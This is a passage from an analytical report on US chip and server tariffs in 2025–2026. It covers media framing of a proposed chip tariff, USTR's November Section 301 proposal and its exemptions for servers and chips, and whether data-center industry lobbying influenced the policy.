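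Global Times criticized the plan on different grounds. Its analyst, Xiang Ligang, called it "essentially industrial protectionism" and doubted that it would bring chip production to the United States, because costs there are higher and skilled workers are scarce. If Xiang is right, data centers would pay the tariff, and Trump would give up some AI capacity without getting many chip factories in return. Global Times is a Chinese state-run newspaper with an interest in that conclusion, but American analysts have also documented higher costs and a shortage of workers.

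The January tariff is the best test of the "contradiction." Trump exempted data centers in the Federal Register text, so the administration had both a chip tariff and a booming data-center industry for most of 2026. Gizmodo's headline is accurate for a tariff that covers servers without an exemption, but too broad for chip tariffs in general.

### A proposal or a decision?

Politico had described discussions that could still change substantially. Tom's Hardware ("weighs"), CoStar News ("under review") and Digitimes ("on the table") kept that uncertainty in their headlines. Others made the tariffs sound more certain. The Free Press Journal wrote that the administration "is preparing" new tariffs, and put Desai's statement under the heading "White House defends the plan", although he had defended the goal of moving chip production home and had not confirmed any plan. CNBC first wrote that the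 administration was "reportedly considering" tariffs, then that the duties "will be imposed" on more products. Some Slashdot commenters reacted as if Trump had already decided.

Lutnick's later CNBC interview made the wording "is preparing" seem more justified. But Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump gov't considering 'targeted' tariff policy for semiconductors, Korea 'closely monitoring' issues* shows that he said "exactly right" in response to a question about tying tariff relief to US investment. The parts of Politico's article most relevant to data centers still relied on unnamed sources.

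Some coverage of the interview claimed more than he had said. Financial News, a South Korean business newspaper, reported on 3 September that the administration "has formalized plans" for a new tariff system. The same morning, South Korea's presidential office told reporters that it did not believe Washington had settled the details.

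## Did the warnings change the policy?

There is no good evidence that the industry's warnings changed the administration's policy, though they may have helped delay a broader chip tariff. In November 2026 US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer proposed tariffs under a different law and exempted most servers and chips, much as the administration had done since April 2025. By early December Trump had apparently neither announced Phase 2 nor ended the data-center exemption.

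### The November proposal

USTR (2026) announced on 25 November that Trade Representative Greer had found unfair practices in 14 economies that led to "structural excess capacity" in manufacturing. According to the National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!*, the term means capacity that government policies keep above what market conditions would support. Greer proposed Section 301 tariffs in response, ranging from 15% for economies such as Taiwan and Japan to 35% for Vietnam.

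The exempt products include servers, chips, storage, personal computers, smartphones and most chipmaking equipment, Mint reported. The list does not include game consoles, televisions, printers, headphones or lithium-ion batteries. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said the tariffs would mainly affect farm and industrial goods that make up just over 20% of the island's exports to the United States, according to ABC Color's *Taiwán confía en mantener aranceles pactados con EE.UU* (2026).

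Greer exempted servers regardless of how buyers use them. A company equipping a 50-megawatt site would benefit as much as one building a huge campus, whereas the January data-center exemption applies only above 100 megawatts. But a product list can leave out things data centers need, such as the lithium-ion batteries many use for backup power, so some developers could still pay more.

China is the main exception. Greer proposed tariffs of up to 20% on most Chinese goods and up to 10% on a separate list, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *USTR Proposes New Section 301 Tariffs On 14 Economies* (2026), and Mint reported that technology would face the lower rate. Part of that 10% may not be new, because the proposed rate is "net of" a duty Greer imposed in July over forced labor, which is 10% or 12.5% for most of the 60 economies affected.

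Crowell & Moring pointed out that none of the notices explains how to do the subtraction. In *Capacity For More Tariffs?* (2026), another law firm, Sheppard, interprets the new tariff as a top-up. On that reading, a Japanese product that already pays 12.5% in combined duties would pay 2.5 points more to reach 15%. A Chinese product that already pays a 10% forced-labor duty might owe nothing extra at the 10% rate. The Chinese rate matters little for complete servers because nearly all of them come from Taiwan and Mexico.

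Greer also investigated Mexico and has not yet made a finding, but he could still make one before he sets the final rates, according to Kelley Drye's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Overcapacity Tariffs On 14 Of 16 Economies Investigated* (2026). Even a tariff on Mexican goods might not apply to many AI servers, because US customs officials treated Pegatron's racks as Taiwanese even though they were assembled in Mexico.

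None of these tariffs is in force. The public can comment until 5 January 2027, hearings begin on 25 January, and Greer has to announce his final decision by 11 March, a year after he opened the investigations. Mint reported that tariffs generally start within 30 days of the decision but can take up to six months.

### Why it does not settle the August proposal

Greer made his proposal under Section 301, while the tariff Politico described in August would come under a separate law, Section 232. A Taiwanese server could therefore enter free of the Section 301 duty in April and owe a 25% Section 232 duty in May if Trump had ended the data-center exemption by then.

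Greer's notices do not stop Trump from raising the Section 232 duty on chips. For every economy except China, they exclude goods subject to certain Section 232 tariffs, including steel, cars, wood products, patented drugs and "semiconductor articles". This saves importers from paying both duties on the same goods, though an importer of Chinese goods could owe both.

### Where Phase 2 stood in early December

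Almost three months after Lutnick confirmed that a chip tariff was coming, Taiwan's cabinet said that Washington had not announced a broader rate, according to *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款*, a 26 November article from the Taiwanese news site UDN. No announcement appears to have followed by early December. The data-center exemption therefore remained in force, although CCIA said in October that it was still under review.

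Trade deals have already limited what Phase 2 could cost. Taiwan negotiated a maximum duty of 15% on chips above its duty-free allowance, or less if the general US rate is lower. For the hypothetical Taiwanese chipmaker with 150,000 taxed wafers worth $40,000 each, that would cut the yearly duty from $1.5 billion to $900 million. If the same rate applied to every supplier and also covered servers, Wagener's 15.6% effective tax on construction would fall to about 9.4%.

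Phase 2 was supposed to begin after trade negotiations ended. The United States had framework agreements with South Korea, Taiwan and Japan by January, according to Mondaq's *Presidential Action On Semiconductors And Critical Minerals Under Section 232* (2026). But in November Greer threatened to raise the Section 301 rate to 25% for Taiwan and South Korea, and 20% for Japan, if he found their commitments unsatisfactory. So negotiations had not ended, which could explain the delay even if data-center companies had no influence.

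### Earlier exemptions for computers and chips

The administration has repeatedly spared computing equipment from its tariffs, or threatened a chip tariff and then delayed or narrowed it.

| Date | Tariff | Treatment of chips and computers |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Emergency tariffs on most countries | Computers and their parts exempt |
| August 2025 | Threat of 100% on chips | Relief promised to companies committed to US production; Trump never imposed the tariff |
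| December 2025 | Section 301 tariff on Chinese chips | 0% until 23 June 2027 |
| January 2026 | Section 232 tariff, Phase 1 | 25% on a narrow range of chips and products, with data centers exempt |
| November 2026 | Proposed Section 301 tariffs on 14 economies | Servers and chips exempt, except from China |

Trump made an even earlier threat in February 2025, when he said he planned a 25% chip tariff by April, according to *Trump enacts 25% tariff on chips* (Buchwald and Eadicicco, 2026). The narrow version took until the following January, so it is not unusual that a broad chip tariff has not arrived three months after an official promised it. Greer has also left the rate on Chinese chips open. Under USTR's *Notice of Action* (2025), he only has to announce it 30 days before the increase in June 2027.

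*The Tariff Exemption Behind the AI Boom*, an essay from the economics newsletter Apricitas, called the exemption for computers and parts the largest in Trump's trade war. The exemption covered $34 billion of imports a month in 2025. Without it, importers would have paid about $8.9 billion more that year, up to the time of writing, at the 10% baseline rate, or about $19.2 billion more at the country-specific rates then in force.

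These estimates look low next to the essay's import figure. A 10% duty on $34 billion of monthly imports is $3.4 billion a month, so $8.9 billion would cover less than three months. Apricitas may have left out Mexican goods that could enter duty-free anyway under the North American trade agreement. The January 2026 exemption could be worth more, up to about $36 billion for the six months of imports Hsiao counted.

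Microsoft absorbed a cost increase of about 15% in 2026 without cutting its plans, so Apricitas went too far in writing that the AI boom "would simply be impossible" if technology companies paid the same tariffs as carmakers or homebuilders. But the essay also suggests why the administration might protect data centers without much persuasion. Investment in computers and software contributed about 0.71 percentage points of the US economy's 3.8% annualized growth in the second quarter of 2025.

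The exemptions suggest a preference that Trump held well before the August 2026 warnings, though earlier lobbying may have influenced it. TechNet and CCIA asked him in August 2025 to avoid overly broad chip tariffs, and five months later he imposed a very narrow one. It is hard to tell from the timing alone whether they persuaded him or asked for something he already wanted.

### Other explanations for the November exemptions

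#### A separate tariff on chips

The administration most likely spared chips because it plans to tax them under Section 232. Greer treated them the same way as steel, cars and patented drugs, which have little to do with the data-center lobby.

CCIA's October argument that AI equipment was in shortage was probably not the deciding reason Greer exempted chips, because his office took nearly the opposite view of Korean memory chips. The office warned in a report that South Korea's expansion "contributes to a potential overcapacity crisis" and that oversupply could come even if demand stayed high, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. takes aim at Korea’s chip expansion*. Greer told CNBC that the Korean government's plans were not a response to actual demand.

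#### Copying the old tariffs

Greer may also have exempted computers because he was restoring earlier tariffs that had exempted them. In *USTR's New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs*, the law firm Hunton compared his rates with those of the emergency tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down in February 2026. The main rates are identical for China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and Switzerland.

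The new product exemptions also overlap with those in the July forced-labor tariffs, according to Torres Trade Law's *Proposed Section 301 Tariffs On 14 Economies* (2026). Greer imposed those tariffs a month before Politico's article, so at least part of the November list predates the August warnings.

#### Trade deals

Taiwan could offer the United States investment in return for favorable treatment. Under their January agreement, Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan would support at least another $250 billion through credit guarantees, according to Foley Hoag's *Trump Administration Adopts A Dual-Track Approach To Restore U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* (2026). A heavy tariff on Taiwanese servers would have put that agreement at risk.

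But Greer also exempted servers and computers from India and Vietnam, which had not finalized trade agreements with the United States. Trade deals may explain the 15% rate for Taiwan and South Korea, but not the whole exemption list.

#### Consumer prices

Concern about prices would explain why Greer exempted smartphones and personal computers, especially during a memory shortage, but not why he also exempted servers, which few households buy, or why he did not exempt televisions, headphones and game consoles.

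Consoles are also missing from Greer's list, which suggests that he didn't simply give the technology industry what it wanted. Device makers had asked the administration in May not to tax products containing chips, and Trump had exempted gaming machines from the January tariff.

### How CCIA's October requests fared

The table shows what had become of the three requests that CCIA published on 23 October, a month before Greer's announcement.

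| Request | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Keep the exemption under Section 232 | Still in force, but with no promise that it will survive Phase 2 |
| Cover all data-center equipment and drop the 100-megawatt minimum | Not granted |
| Apply the exemption to Section 301 | Largely granted for servers, chips and storage, though not for batteries or Chinese technology |

Greer's proposal came close to what CCIA had requested on Section 301, and he could have seen the request before he finished the proposal. But his office had been collecting opinions for months. It heard nearly 140 witnesses in May and received more than 1,070 written comments, according to Sheppard. The private meetings that Politico reported were with Commerce Department officials, who do not run Section 301 investigations.

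Greer also had supporters to satisfy. On 2 December his office publicized statements from trade and industry groups backing the new tariffs, according to EconoTimes' *US trade groups back proposed tariffs on excess production* (2026).

One of CCIA's arguments was weak. Wagener warned of a "price spiral" if the government kept responding to rising server prices with tariffs, which raise prices further. But one tariff would not by itself lead to another, because US import statistics record the value of goods before duty. The tariff would raise what American buyers pay, but not the import price that Wagener says prompted it.

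### What would show that lobbying worked?

If Trump keeps the data-center exemption in Phase 2, that alone will be weak evidence of the industry's influence, because he has favored such exemptions since 2025. Dropping the 100-megawatt minimum would be better evidence, because the administration has used that threshold twice and has shown no wish of its own to change it. Tariff relief for large buyers of American-made chips, which 19 trade associations requested in May, would also suggest that the industry had influenced the policy.

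Internal Commerce Department documents could answer the question more directly. If an August draft put tariffs on servers and a later draft did not, memos or emails from the weeks between might show whether officials cited the industry's cost estimates, a trade negotiation or something else. The department has not published any draft.

The Section 301 process offers an earlier and more public test. Data-center companies have until 5 January to ask Greer to exempt other equipment, such as backup batteries. If he exempts it in the final list in March, the written comments will show who asked and why. But carmakers or electricity companies might have asked for the same exemption, so it may not be clear whose request persuaded him.
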